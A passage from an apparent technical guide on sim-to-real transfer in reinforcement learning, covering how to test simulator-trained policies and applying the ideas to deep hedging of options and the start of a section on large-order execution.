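*Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) describes two related methods. MBPO uses an ensemble of learned models and simulates only a few steps at a time, starting from states recorded on the real system. If each simulated step has a 2% chance of a serious error, 90% of five-step simulations contain no serious errors, compared with 13% of 100-step ones. H2O trains on both a simulator and a log of real data, and lowers the estimated values of simulated actions where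 the simulator doesn't match the data, so it needs real data from the situations where the policy has to work well.

### Fine-tuning on real data

Fine-tuning continues training the policy on the real system to maximize real reward. The engineer runs the simulator-trained policy, records what happens and makes small updates, often mixing in simulated episodes so that training on a few real ones does not overwrite what the policy learned in simulation.

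A policy that already works fairly well also gets more information from each pass/fail reward than one that rarely succeeds. He and Xu give the example of RCAN, a robot-grasping system that converts camera images into a standard simulated style. It succeeded in 70% of real grasps with no real-world training and in 91% after 5,000 real grasps. The 91% rate was comparable to that of a system trained on 580,000 real attempts, though the two also differed in other ways.

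Fine-tuning uses up real episodes, and the policy may do damage during the process. A policy fine-tuned on a small set of episodes can also come to rely on details specific to them, such as the lighting in one laboratory. If a bank has 112 independent hedging episodes, fine-tuning could easily fit chance patterns in them, and using them all would leave none for testing.

### Effects missing from every simulator

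Methods that train only in simulation give no guarantee about an effect that every simulator in the set leaves out. Suppose the real table has a raised edge in front of the target. A hard push gets over it half the time and scores 50 on average, while a soft push always fails and scores 0. The coin toss would average 25 points, far below its guaranteed 60. Training on a wider range of friction wouldn't help, because no level of friction has the same effect as an edge.

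A robust policy may still cope with some effects that its simulator lacks. For example, a policy that has learned to withstand random shoves may also handle a dragging cable. Kim and Sreenath report that their method performed better than other robust methods under dynamics outside the training range. This depends on the missing effect resembling a disturbance in the policy's training, and the engineer can't check that resemblance in the simulator.

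*Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that adapting a policy to real data can reduce a mismatch with the simulator even when its causes are unknown, but that such methods typically assume a substantial amount of real data. The data must also include the effect that the simulator missed. If a cable snags once in 200 episodes on average, there is a 78% chance that 50 real episodes will contain no snag.

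## Testing a policy trained in simulation

A high training score is weak evidence that a policy will work, because optimization favors policies that perform better in the simulator than in reality. Whoever approves the policy should ask for the cheapest and safest tests first, starting with more simulation, then moving to logged real data, supervised real trials, and finally a limited release. The team should freeze the policy and write down the pass mark before seeing any results.

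### Tests in simulation

The easiest test runs the policy in simulation with parameter values that weren't used in training. If friction ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 in training, the team can also score the policy at 0.3 and 0.9. A gradual drop in score outside the training range is reassuring, but a collapse at 0.85 means that a small error in the fitted friction could cause failure. This test can't reveal effects that the simulator's equations leave out, such as a dragging cable.

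A second simulator can reveal some of the first one's errors if another team built it independently, with different software. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands, describes a set of two-handed grasps that succeeded 54% of the time in one simulator. When other researchers ran the same grasps in a different simulator with lower friction, about half as many succeeded. The 54% therefore depended heavily on the simulator's assumptions, but the comparison doesn't show which simulator was closer to reality, or whether the software or the friction mattered more. Agreement between two simulators would also be limited evidence, because both may make the same error, such as treating flexible parts as rigid.

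The team should also search for conditions that make the policy fail. If it fails in one of every 1,000 combinations of conditions, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing every failure. A search program instead changes the starting position, friction, delays and disturbances in whatever direction lowers the policy's score. Engineers then have to judge whether the conditions it finds could really occur. Even if the program finds no failures, it may have missed some because it searched poorly.

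Finally, a simple baseline controller should go through all the same tests. If it scores 95 and the new policy scores 96, the improvement may not justify the risk. An existing controller also has a real-world record to compare with its simulator score. If it succeeds 98% of the time in the simulator but 85% in reality, the simulator is too easy, and the new policy's score may be even more inflated.

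Several signs suggest that a policy is exploiting the simulator:

- Its score falls sharply in the second simulator, with a shorter simulation time step, or with a little added noise.
- Its simulated score keeps rising during training while its score in the second simulator or in reality falls.
- It beats a physical or economic limit, for example by gaining energy from nowhere or earning steady profits without risk.
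- It relies on rapid vibration, extreme contact forces or objects that overlap.
- It spends much of its time in states that are rare in the recordings used to fit the simulator.
- Its successes include simulator faults. Abuelsamen describes a reported 94% success rate for handing over an object that counted episodes in which the object passed through the giver's hand.

An unusual policy may still be a good one, so engineers should watch the episodes before rejecting it.

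### How well simulated rankings match real ones

A simulator's scores can be inaccurate and still put policies in the right order, so researchers often compare the simulated ranking with the one from real-world tests. They can measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The evidence from robots is mixed. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies that follow written instructions, using three simulators and 1,115 real trials. The simulators' average correlations with the real ranking were 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70. The simulator that averaged 0.575 matched the real ranking exactly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but had a correlation of zero when they changed the lighting and image quality.

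Briefly fine-tuning the policies on simulated demonstrations raised the best simulator's correlation to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the simulator was less accurate about which changes hurt each policy than it had been without fine-tuning.

Five policies are too few for a precise answer. In any one condition, a random ordering of five would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) also compared five policies and found a Kendall's τ of 0.60. If there were no ties, the simulator ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly.

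In other studies, simulated tests agreed better with real ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.970 between a learned simulator's ranking of eight policies and a leaderboard based on real trials. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones, but comparisons between policies remained valid.

Some checks use much less data. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulation with reality on one task and three policies. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 method-task pairs into one correlation, because rank correlations within each task are unstable with only four methods. A pooled correlation can be high just because some tasks are hard both in simulation and in reality, even if the simulator ranks the methods wrongly within each task.

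These results are probably too optimistic for RL. Most of the policies learned from demonstrations, so they had little chance to exploit the simulator that scored them. A simulated ranking can help a team reduce 20 candidates to three, but the team still needs real data to approve one.

### Evaluation on logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a new policy, π, from real episodes produced by a different policy, μ. It puts nothing at risk because nobody has to run π. These episodes must be separate from any used to fit the simulator or train π.

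The basic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Under π, the probability of an episode is

P(s₁) × π(a₁ ∣ s₁) × P(s₂ ∣ s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ ∣ s₂) × …

Under μ, it is the same product with μ in place of π. Dividing the first product by the second cancels every probability that belongs to the environment and leaves the importance weight:

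w = [π(a₁ ∣ s₁) / μ(a₁ ∣ s₁)] × … × [π(a_H ∣ s_H) / μ(a_H ∣ s_H)]

If G is an episode's total reward, then V(π) is the average of wG over episodes from μ, so the team can estimate V(π) by averaging wG over the log, without a model of the system. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) points out that this estimate remains unbiased even if the recorded state leaves out something important. But the team must know how likely the old policy was to choose each action, and, as in offline RL, the log must cover the new policy's actions.

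Long episodes make the estimate extremely noisy. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the new policy always makes a fixed choice in each state. About one logged episode in a million (2²⁰) matches the new policy at every step. A matching episode gets a weight of about a million, and the others get zero. With 10,000 logged episodes, there is a 99% chance that none matches and the estimate is zero. If the old policy instead picked the new policy's action 90% of the time at each step, about 12% of episodes would match, each with a weight of about 8.

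The alternatives reduce this noise by accepting some bias or making further assumptions.

| Method | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | Divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes | Enough matching episodes to keep the bias small |
| Per-decision importance sampling | Weights each reward only by the choices made before it | Known action probabilities; works best when rewards come early |
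| Marginalized importance sampling | Weights rewards by how often each policy reaches a state at that step | A state that includes everything relevant, and a log that covers the states the new policy reaches |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Learns the new policy's Q values from single time steps | The same, plus a function flexible enough to represent those values |
| Fitted model | Runs the new policy in a simulator learned from the log | An accurate model wherever the new policy goes |
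| Doubly robust estimation | Corrects estimated Q values with importance weights | Known action probabilities, and either good Q estimates or moderate weights for a precise answer |

Guo and colleagues prove that even weighted importance sampling can need a number of episodes that grows as 2ᴴ. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that per-decision weights do not always reduce the noise. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019) designed the marginalized method in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* to avoid this exponential growth.

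*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in eight environments and found that none was clearly best. Among the direct methods, which estimate values by regression, fitted Q evaluation did best when data were limited. One of the strongest hybrids, which combined fitted Q evaluation with importance weights, came within 10% of the best method in only 30% of the conditions.

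Choosing which estimate to believe is also hard. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain that a team can't measure the error of estimated Q values directly on held-out logs. The obvious check, comparing Q(s, a) with the next reward plus the discounted Q value of the next state, also picks up random variation in the next state, and some wrong Q functions make that variation look smaller.

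The approver should therefore ask for several estimates and for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If this is 15 for a log of 10,000 episodes, the importance-sampling estimate is about as reliable as an average over 15 episodes. Off-policy evaluation is most useful for rejecting a bad policy or assessing a small change to the old policy. If actions don't affect the outside process, as in the inventory example, replay avoids most of these problems.

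### How many real trials

If a policy's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so zero failures in n trials supports a failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% takes about 300 trials with no failures. One failure in those 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Comparing two policies takes more. To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each policy needs about

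n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power).

| Question | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Is the failure rate below 10%? | 30 without a failure |
| Is it below 1%? | 300 without a failure |
| Is it below 0.1%? | 3,000 without a failure |
| Is success 80% or 50%? | 36 per policy |
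| Is success 70% or 60%? | 350 per policy |
| Is success 95% or 90%? | 430 per policy |

Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical number at 10 to 60. With ten trials and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026).

A team can run fewer trials by stopping early, but repeating an ordinary test after every trial until the result looks significant produces too many false alarms. Snyder and colleagues' method works like a series of bets, in which the team starts with one imaginary unit of money and stakes part of it on the new policy before each pair of trials. The money grows when the new policy scores higher and shrinks when the old one does. If the new policy is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the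 team can stop and declare an improvement once the money reaches that amount. Scores can include partial credit for unfinished tasks. On existing robot data, this method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials.

When each episode is scored by total reward instead of pass or fail, the standard error of the mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation across episodes and n is the number of episodes. With s = 20 points and 100 episodes, the standard error is 2 points, so the 95% interval extends about 4 points each way. Detecting a difference of a tenth of s between two policies takes about 1,570 episodes each, which is a serious obstacle for noisy results such as hedging profits. A small sample may also miss rare large losses and make s too low.

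All these formulas assume independent trials. *Physical AI* (2026) lists shared setups, operators and continuous operation as reasons why robot trials may be correlated. If a team runs m trials in each session, and results from the same session have a correlation of ρ, the earlier correction for correlated assets becomes

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If trials in the same session have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, ten sessions of 30 trials give about as much information as 77 independent trials. The standard error is roughly double what it would be for 300 independent trials, and zero failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 4% instead of 1%. Spreading the trials over more sessions improves the estimate more than lengthening each session.

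*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is an example of a careful comparison. It reports 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, run in random order by operators who didn't know which policy was running. Its results also show why simulated and real trials must use the same success rule. Robots turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation, apparently because the simulator stopped episodes sooner. When the simulator's time limit was applied to the real trials, their success rate was similarly low.

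Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed to evaluate a policy if the team measures the simulator's bias. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run some trials both in simulation and on the robot, then add the average difference (real minus simulated) to the mean of a much larger set of simulations. If the policy averages 0.80 in simulation and does 0.10 worse on the robot in the paired trials, the estimate is 0.70. With 60 paired trials, this method saved 20% to 25% of the real trials when simulated and real results had correlations of 0.59 and 0.72. It saved nothing when the correlation was about zero. If simulated and real results have the same variance, the correlation has to exceed 0.5 for the method to help.

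### Staged release

A policy that fails on average once in 500 episodes has a 55% chance of completing 300 test episodes without a failure, so the release should limit the damage that an undiscovered failure can do.

Testing can start with shadow running, in which the policy receives live data and proposes actions while the existing controller stays in charge. This exposes late responses, absurd actions and inputs outside the training range. It can't show how the system would respond to the new policy's actions, except where those actions don't affect the outside process.

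Next, the policy acts within tight limits on force, speed or order size. The team should first test it in the simulator with the same limits, because a policy that relies on strong corrections may fail when it can make only weak ones. Good results under tight limits are weak evidence of how the policy will behave under wider ones, so the team needs new evidence each time it relaxes the limits.

A fallback controller takes over when the policy responds too late or the system approaches a dangerous state. It must take over while recovery is still possible. Suppose the fallback for the cart can save a pole leaning up to 6°, and the pole is falling at 60° a second. Switching at 4° leaves time for fewer than two decisions before the pole passes 6°. The team should test the handover itself, and count every takeover as a failure of the policy.

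The team keeps monitoring the policy after full release, because the real system can drift away from the conditions in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues mention changes in temperature, as well as wear, which can change a robot's stiffness and cause vibrations. Waiting for failures is a slow way to detect this drift. Even if the team knows that the old failure rate was 1%, detecting a rise to 2% takes about 1,000 episodes at 80% power.

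The simulator's prediction errors give an earlier warning. At each time step, a program can compare the real next state with the simulated one. If the errors in a joint angle normally average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2°, the average of 100 independent errors has a standard deviation of only 0.02°, so a steady error of 0.1° is easy to detect. The program should also check whether measured quantities such as friction or price volatility have left the range used in training.

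The team should decide in advance which readings will trigger tighter limits or a return to the fallback controller. It can then refit the simulator and retrain, but the new policy has to pass the same tests before release.

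## Finance: hedging options with a policy trained on simulated prices

Hedging an option suits simulated training in one respect, because a known formula gives the amount the seller will owe based on the price. But, as described earlier, market prices follow no known laws, and the record of real prices is short.

### Options, delta and vega

A call option pays the amount by which an asset's price ends above a fixed level, called the strike, or nothing if it ends below. If the strike is 100 and a share index finishes at 108, the bank that sold the option owes 8 points. To hedge, the bank trades the index so that its trading gains roughly match what it owes.

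Suppose the index stands at 100 and the option has 60 trading days left. The option's value depends on volatility, which measures how widely the index moves. At a volatility of 20% a year and an interest rate of zero, the option is worth 3.89 under the Black-Scholes formula, the standard one for pricing options. Delta is the change in this value when the index rises by one point, here 0.52. If the bank holds 0.52 units of the index, its gains and losses on them roughly offset those on the option when the index moves slightly. If the index then rises to 105, delta rises to about 0.71 and the bank has to buy another 0.19 units. Repeating this adjustment is called delta hedging. It would remove all risk if the bank could trade continuously at no cost and volatility never changed.

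Vega is the change in the option's value when volatility rises by one percentage point, here 0.19. A fixed holding of the index does not offset a change in volatility by itself, so traders also buy a second option. A similar option with 120 days left has a vega of 0.27 and a delta of 0.53. The standard two-instrument hedge, called delta-vega hedging, holds

- second option: vega of the sold option / vega of the second option ≈ 0.71 units
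- index: delta of the sold option − 0.71 × delta of the second option ≈ 0.15 units

Traders get the volatility from an option's market price. The option's implied volatility is the value at which the Black-Scholes formula gives that price, as Wiese and colleagues explain.

### Deep hedging

Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Hedging*, replaced these formulas with a neural network that chooses the holdings directly. The bank's final profit or loss is

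P&L = p₀ − Z + Σ δₖ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − Σ cₖ(δₖ − δₖ₋₁)

Here p₀ is the cash the bank received for the option, Z is what it owes at the end, Sₖ is the asset's price at time step k, δₖ is the holding over the next step, and cₖ is the cost of changing the holding. The network can use any information available at the time, including its previous holding, which matters because costs depend on how much the holding changes. The training objective is a measure of risk, such as expected shortfall. The method also prices the option at the smallest payment that would leave the bank no worse off for selling it, assuming the bank hedges as well as it can.

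The bank's trades do not affect the simulated price, so a program can differentiate through each path, as in the inventory problems described earlier, instead of relying on RL's random trials. If the index rises from 100 to 102 in one step, for example, holding 0.1 more units would have earned another 0.2 points, less any extra trading cost. Each simulated path therefore shows how every holding along it should have changed.

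Expected shortfall looks harder to differentiate because it depends on which episodes turn out worst. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, use a known way to write such measures as ordinary averages. For the worst 5% of episodes,

expected shortfall = min over ω of [ ω + E[max(−P&L − ω, 0)] / 0.05 ]

The best ω is the loss that 5% of episodes exceed, and the program trains ω together with the network's weights.

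RL can solve the same problem and remains useful when the simulator can't be differentiated, but it needs a reward for each step. A common choice is P&L − λ(P&L)², where P&L is the step's profit or loss and λ sets how strongly the bank dislikes risk. The sum of these rewards only approximates the intended objective, which is the mean of the final P&L minus λ times its variance. The approximation is good when the profits of different steps are uncorrelated and small on average.

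### From simulated prices to S&P 500 options

Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026), in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy with PPO on simulated prices and then tested it on real ones. Their simulator is the Heston model, in which the variance ν of the price changes randomly over time:

dν = κ(ν̄ − ν) dt + η√ν dW

The first term pulls the variance back toward a long-run level ν̄ at a speed κ. The second adds random movements dW, whose size depends on η. These movements tend to raise the variance when the price falls. Colombi and colleagues fitted the model's five parameters to option prices separately for each of 251 trading days in 2018. The average ν̄ corresponds to a volatility of about 22%, and at the average κ, half of any deviation disappears in about 43 trading days. Four of the five parameters reached the edge of their permitted range on at least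 one day, which suggests that the model did not fit every day well.

The policy receives only information available to a trader: the prices of the index and both options, its own holdings and the time left on each option. It does not receive the simulator's hidden variance. In early tests without trading costs, it closely reproduced the delta-vega hedge calculated from the Heston model, which is nearly optimal when trading is free. With costs of 0.01% for the index and 1% for options, the policy halved the bank's trading costs but left more risk, and the delta-vega hedge scored slightly better overall. When Colombi and colleagues raised the option cost to 5%, the policy scored clearly better, mainly because it traded less.

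Before testing the policy on real prices, they trained it on 360,000 simulated episodes of 60 daily decisions each, or about 86,000 years of trading. They then ran it, without further training, on S&P 500 options from 2019 to 2022 and compared it with the Black-Scholes hedges that traders commonly use. The table gives results as percentages of the index value at the start of each episode. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the final profit or loss.

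| | Delta hedge | Delta-vega hedge | RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in the simulator | 1.286 | 0.582 | 0.481 |
| Spread on S&P 500 data | 1.174 | 0.560 | 0.484 |
| Mean P&L on S&P 500 data | −0.339 | −0.047 | 0.051 |
| Trading costs on S&P 500 data | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of episodes | 4.78 | 1.84 | 0.97 |
| Spread in 2019 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.306 |
| Spread in 2020 | 2.182 | 1.032 | 0.718 |
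| Spread in 2021 | 0.581 | 0.255 | 0.378 |
| Spread in 2022 | 0.319 | 0.365 | 0.458 |

On the real data, the policy's spread was 59% lower than the delta hedge's, and the delta-vega hedge's was 52% lower. In the simulator, the reductions were 63% and 55%, so the sim-to-real gap in this measure was small. Most of the benefit came from using a second option, which does not require RL.

The policy's lead over the delta-vega hedge also depended heavily on 2020, when the pandemic caused a market crash. Outside that year, the policy reduced the spread by 19% compared with delta hedging, while the delta-vega hedge reduced it by 28%. In 2022 the policy's spread was larger than either standard hedge's.

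The policy's holdings show the simulator's influence. It held an average of 0.76 units of the second option on the simulated test data and 0.77 on the real data, while the standard delta-vega hedge held 0.70 on both. The policy held more because, in the Heston model, a sudden rise in variance affects short options more than long ones, so a bank needs more of the long option to offset the short one. At the average κ, such a rise increases the expected average variance over the next 60 days by 64% of the initial rise, but over the next 190 days by only 31%, because the variance has more time to fall back. The standard hedge assumes that both implied volatilities move by the same amount.

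This habit may have been right for 2020, if short-term volatility did move more. But by the standard measure, the extra holding also left the policy with a position that gained when volatility rose. This position was largest in 2020, at about 18% of the sold option's vega. Part of the policy's advantage that year could therefore have come from rising volatility rather than better hedging, and the yearly totals don't show how much came from each.

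### What 15 windows can establish

The test contains 1,193 episodes, but they come from only 15 separate windows of 60 trading days. All the options in a window share the same index history, so Colombi and colleagues treat 15 as the effective sample size.

The policy's average profit was 0.051%, with a standard deviation of 0.484%. With 15 independent observations, the standard error is 0.484/√15 = 0.125%, more than twice the average itself. For an average of this size to stand two standard errors from zero, the number of windows n must satisfy

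0.051 = 2 × 0.484 / √n

which gives n ≈ 360. At 60 trading days each, 360 windows would take about 86 years. Even that would give only about an even chance of a significant result if the true mean were 0.051%. An 80% chance would take about 700 windows, or 168 years.

These figures are rough because 0.484% is the spread across individual episodes, and averages over whole windows would vary less if episodes within a window were only partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the 86 years would fall to about 43. Comparing two hedges on the same windows could also take less time, since price movements that affect both would partly cancel.

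The reduction in spread is easier to establish. With 15 independent observations from a normal distribution, an estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 19% of its value. A reduction of 59% is large compared with that error, although much of it came from one crash. The policy's spread was only 14% below the delta-vega hedge's, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The evidence for using two instruments is therefore much stronger than the evidence for replacing the standard two-instrument hedge with RL.

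### Profiting from a drift that may not exist

Colombi and colleagues trained on simulated prices with no drift (an average upward or downward trend) and no expected profit from trading options. A simulator fitted to past price movements usually has both drift and expected profit. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Hedging: Learning to Remove the Drift under Trading Frictions*, point out that the S&P 500 had risen over the previous ten years. A policy trained on similar prices learns that it can profit by owning the index and selling put options, which pay out when the index falls, so it combines a hedge with a bet on the market.

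Suppose simulated prices rise by an average of μ = 1.5 points per episode, with a standard deviation of σ = 10 points, and the objective is the mean P&L minus λ times its variance. If the hedge's remaining error is unrelated to the index, the policy will add an extra holding of

x = μ / (2λσ²)

With λ = 0.05, x is 0.15 units, whatever option the bank has sold. In the simulator, this extra holding earns an average of 0.225 points per episode. If the real drift is zero, it earns nothing on average and adds a risk of 1.5 points. The drift estimated from 5,000 days of data has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points a year, as calculated earlier, so an error large enough to cause this is quite possible.

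Buehler, Murray and colleagues remove the drift by changing how much each simulated path counts:

1. Train a policy with no option to hedge, so that it looks only for profitable trades in the simulator.
2. Give less weight to paths on which this policy gained and more weight to paths on which it lost.
3. Train the hedging policy on the reweighted paths.

For example, suppose the price rises by 10 points on 60% of paths and falls by 10 on the other 40%. The right weights are 0.83 for each rising path and 1.25 for each falling one. Each outcome then has a total weight of 50%, so the average movement is zero.

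The weights come from a utility function u, which describes how much the trader values each level of profit. At the best position, a small increase in the holding must leave expected utility unchanged, so E[u′(gain) × price change] = 0. Weighting each path by u′(gain) therefore makes the weighted average price change zero. In a market with trading costs, any remaining drift is too small to cover the cost of trading on it. Reweighting doesn't change the paths, so crashes and turbulent periods remain in the training data.

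Reweighting also removes any real profit opportunity. A bank may accept this because it can decide separately whether to bet on the market. The result also depends on finding the best trading policy in the first step, since a profitable trade that training misses may remain after reweighting. Reweighting can also leave errors in the simulated volatility or in how the simulated prices move together.

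Reweighting can't repair a simulator whose prices allow a riskless profit, because the policy in the first step would keep increasing its position without limit. Such a profit exists if, for example, a call costs more than an otherwise identical call with a lower strike, since the call with the higher strike can never pay more. Wiese and colleagues prevent this by having their simulator generate transformed prices, which rule out riskless profit whenever they are positive.

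### Why realistic prices may not produce good hedges

Researchers usually judge a price generator by comparing statistics, such as the variance of returns or the frequency of large moves, with those of the real market. Hashimoto, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism*, propose a different measure, the compatibility gap:

Γ = max over hedging policies h of | risk of h in the real market − risk of h in the simulator |

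Γ corresponds to the largest value error in the earlier loss bound, but it measures error in risk instead of value. Training in the simulator adds at most the learning error plus 2Γ to the risk.

Matching the statistics of real prices does not guarantee a small gap. Suppose a real price moves up or down by one point with equal probability, while a generated price stays unchanged 75% of the time and moves up or down by two points 12.5% of the time each. Both moves have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. A call whose strike is one point above the current price never pays anything in the real market, so the bank should hold none of the asset. In the generated market, the call pays one point when the price rises by two, and holding 0.25 units of the asset minimizes the variance. A bank that learned this hedge would add risk in the real market to a position that had none.

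Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general version. Given any finite list of suitable statistics and a policy whose loss is not a weighted sum of them plus a constant, there are two markets that match on every statistic in the list but give that policy different average losses. The theorem does not show that such pairs are common.

They also tested whether the gap predicts worse hedging, using a Heston simulator as the "real" market and a constant-volatility simulator for training. They kept the two markets the same and varied the option, strike and trading cost. Tasks with larger estimated gaps generally showed larger losses from training in the wrong simulator. Lookback options, whose payoff depends on the highest price reached, had larger gaps and losses than ordinary calls. But the bound was very loose. For one ordinary call, 2Γ was about 100 times the median extra risk.

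The test on real prices used Japan's Nikkei 225 index. Hashimoto and colleagues fitted three classical simulators to data from 2018 to 2022 and trained a neural generator on data from the same period. They trained three types of hedging policy on each generator's prices and tested them on data from January 2023 to February 2026. The neural generator was more realistic than the constant-volatility model on all eight statistics. But the best combination of generator and policy used the constant-volatility model in two of the four hedging tasks and the neural generator in none.

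This result is weaker than it sounds. When Hashimoto and colleagues ranked the generators separately for each type of policy and task, the neural generator came first in six of the 12 cases and the constant-volatility model in three. In the two tasks where the constant-volatility model ranked first overall, its average risk was only about 2% below that of the best combination using the neural generator. The test period has 771 trading days, enough for at most 38 separate 20-day episodes, so the worst 5% is only about two episodes. In this experiment, a higher realism score did not reliably lead to a better hedge, but the results can't establish which generator is best. A bank should therefore compare generators by hedging performance on held-out real prices as well as by their statistics.

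### Training against altered price paths

He and colleagues tested how easily small changes in prices can damage a deep hedging policy. An adversary altered simulated price paths to increase the policy's loss. Only the average size of the changes was limited, so the adversary could make larger changes to paths where the policy was more vulnerable. With a limit of 0.1, the standard policy's loss rose from 1.93 to about 2.45, and with a limit of 0.5 it reached 8.07.

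They then trained policies on both the original and the altered paths. This helped much more when there were few original paths. With 5,000 paths, the average loss on new simulated paths was 2.86, compared with 6.21 for standard training. With the largest training sets, of up to 100,000 paths, both methods reached about 1.95. The pattern was similar when He and colleagues changed the simulator's parameters by up to 10%. Much of the benefit therefore came from preventing overfitting to a small sample, which a bank can do more simply by generating more paths, where that is possible.

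The test on real prices used one path for each of five large American companies, starting on March 9, 2020. Each path began at a price of 10, and the table shows the average P&L over the five paths.

| Simulator parameters in training | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at one estimate | −2.19 | −0.40 |
| Drawn from a range of past estimates | −0.43 | −0.37 |

Either method avoided most of the loss. Adding adversarial training to varied parameters helped little and made the result slightly worse for two of the companies. All five paths cover the same market crash, so they are closer to one test than to five.

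### Training on real prices instead

The most direct evidence against simulated training comes from *Empirical Deep Hedging*, a 2023 study by Mikkilä and Kanniainen. According to Colombi and colleagues, who call the study the most systematic of its kind to date, a policy trained on real intraday S&P 500 prices did better than one trained in simulation.

Colombi and colleagues still prefer simulation, because real prices are scarce and reflect only the market conditions that occurred, and because engineers can check a policy in a simulator they fully understand. These are good reasons to use a simulator, but their experiment did not include a policy trained on real prices, so it is not evidence against Mikkilä and Kanniainen's result. If a bank's trades are too small to move the market, replaying real prices avoids errors in the price model. Prices recorded many times a day also supply far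 more time steps than daily prices, although they don't add more crashes or other rare market conditions. A better simulator, however, might have changed Mikkilä and Kanniainen's result.

*Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (Kumar, 2026), a study of Bitcoin options, shows what can happen when there is too little real data. Kumar trained three networks on 8,922 real episodes, each lasting at most 24 hours. The data cover only the first day of each month, so these episodes came from about 37 days. The 11,546 test episodes came from another 16 days.

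The benchmarks for the networks were delta hedging and a classical rule called the no-trade band, which leaves the holding alone while it is within a permitted range around delta and otherwise trades only enough to bring it to the edge of that range.

| | Mean P&L per episode | Trading cost | Trades per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-trade band | −$30 | $7.91 | 2.5 |
| Delta hedge | −$39 | $9.70 | 20.4 |
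| Three networks | −$47 to −$51 | $9.43 to $9.97 | 20.4 |

Kumar resampled whole days to allow for the correlation between episodes. One network did $17 worse than the band on average, with a 95% interval from $5 to $30. It also did $8 worse than delta hedging, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Kumar writes that the networks lost to every classical method on every measure, but two of the three networks had slightly lower trading costs than delta hedging.

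The networks traded at almost every opportunity, even when training penalized trading heavily. Kumar suggests two reasons: too little training data, and a network design with no built-in way to leave a holding unchanged. One of the policy types Hashimoto and colleagues tested addresses the second problem by outputting a no-trade band instead of a single holding. Kumar's results show that thousands of real episodes from a few dozen days may not be enough for a network to match a simple rule. Kumar did not test whether training on simulated prices would have helped.

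A bank can also reduce how much a policy has to learn from real prices. Schmid and Oeltz (2025), in *Towards a fast and robust deep hedging approach*, train one network on many simulated markets and give each market its own short list of numbers as an extra input. To adapt to a new market, they refit only that list. In a test with constant-volatility markets, one number per market was enough, and that number varied almost linearly with volatility. Dupret, Hainaut and Motte (2026), in *Deep kernel hedging*, instead restrict the hedge to a class of smoother functions and penalize complexity. They report competitive results on simulated and real data, especially when training data are scarce.

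## Finance: executing large orders that move the price

The hedging studies assume that the bank's trades do not affect prices. A pension fund that sells a large block of shares can't assume this, because its own selling lowers the price it gets. Traders call this effect "market impact" and the problem of completing a large order cheaply "optimal execution".

### The order book and the cost of selling

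Many exchanges use a limit order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A limit order waits in the book until someone trades with it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately with the best offers waiting. Suppose the highest bids, or offers to buy, are for 1,000 shares at $100.00, 2,000 at $99.99 and 3,000 at $99.98. A market order to sell 6,000 shares uses up all three, and anyone who sells before new bids arrive gets less than $99.98.

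Brokers therefore split a large order into smaller ones and give the order book time to refill. A slower sale moves the price less, but it carries more risk that the price will fall before the sale is finished.

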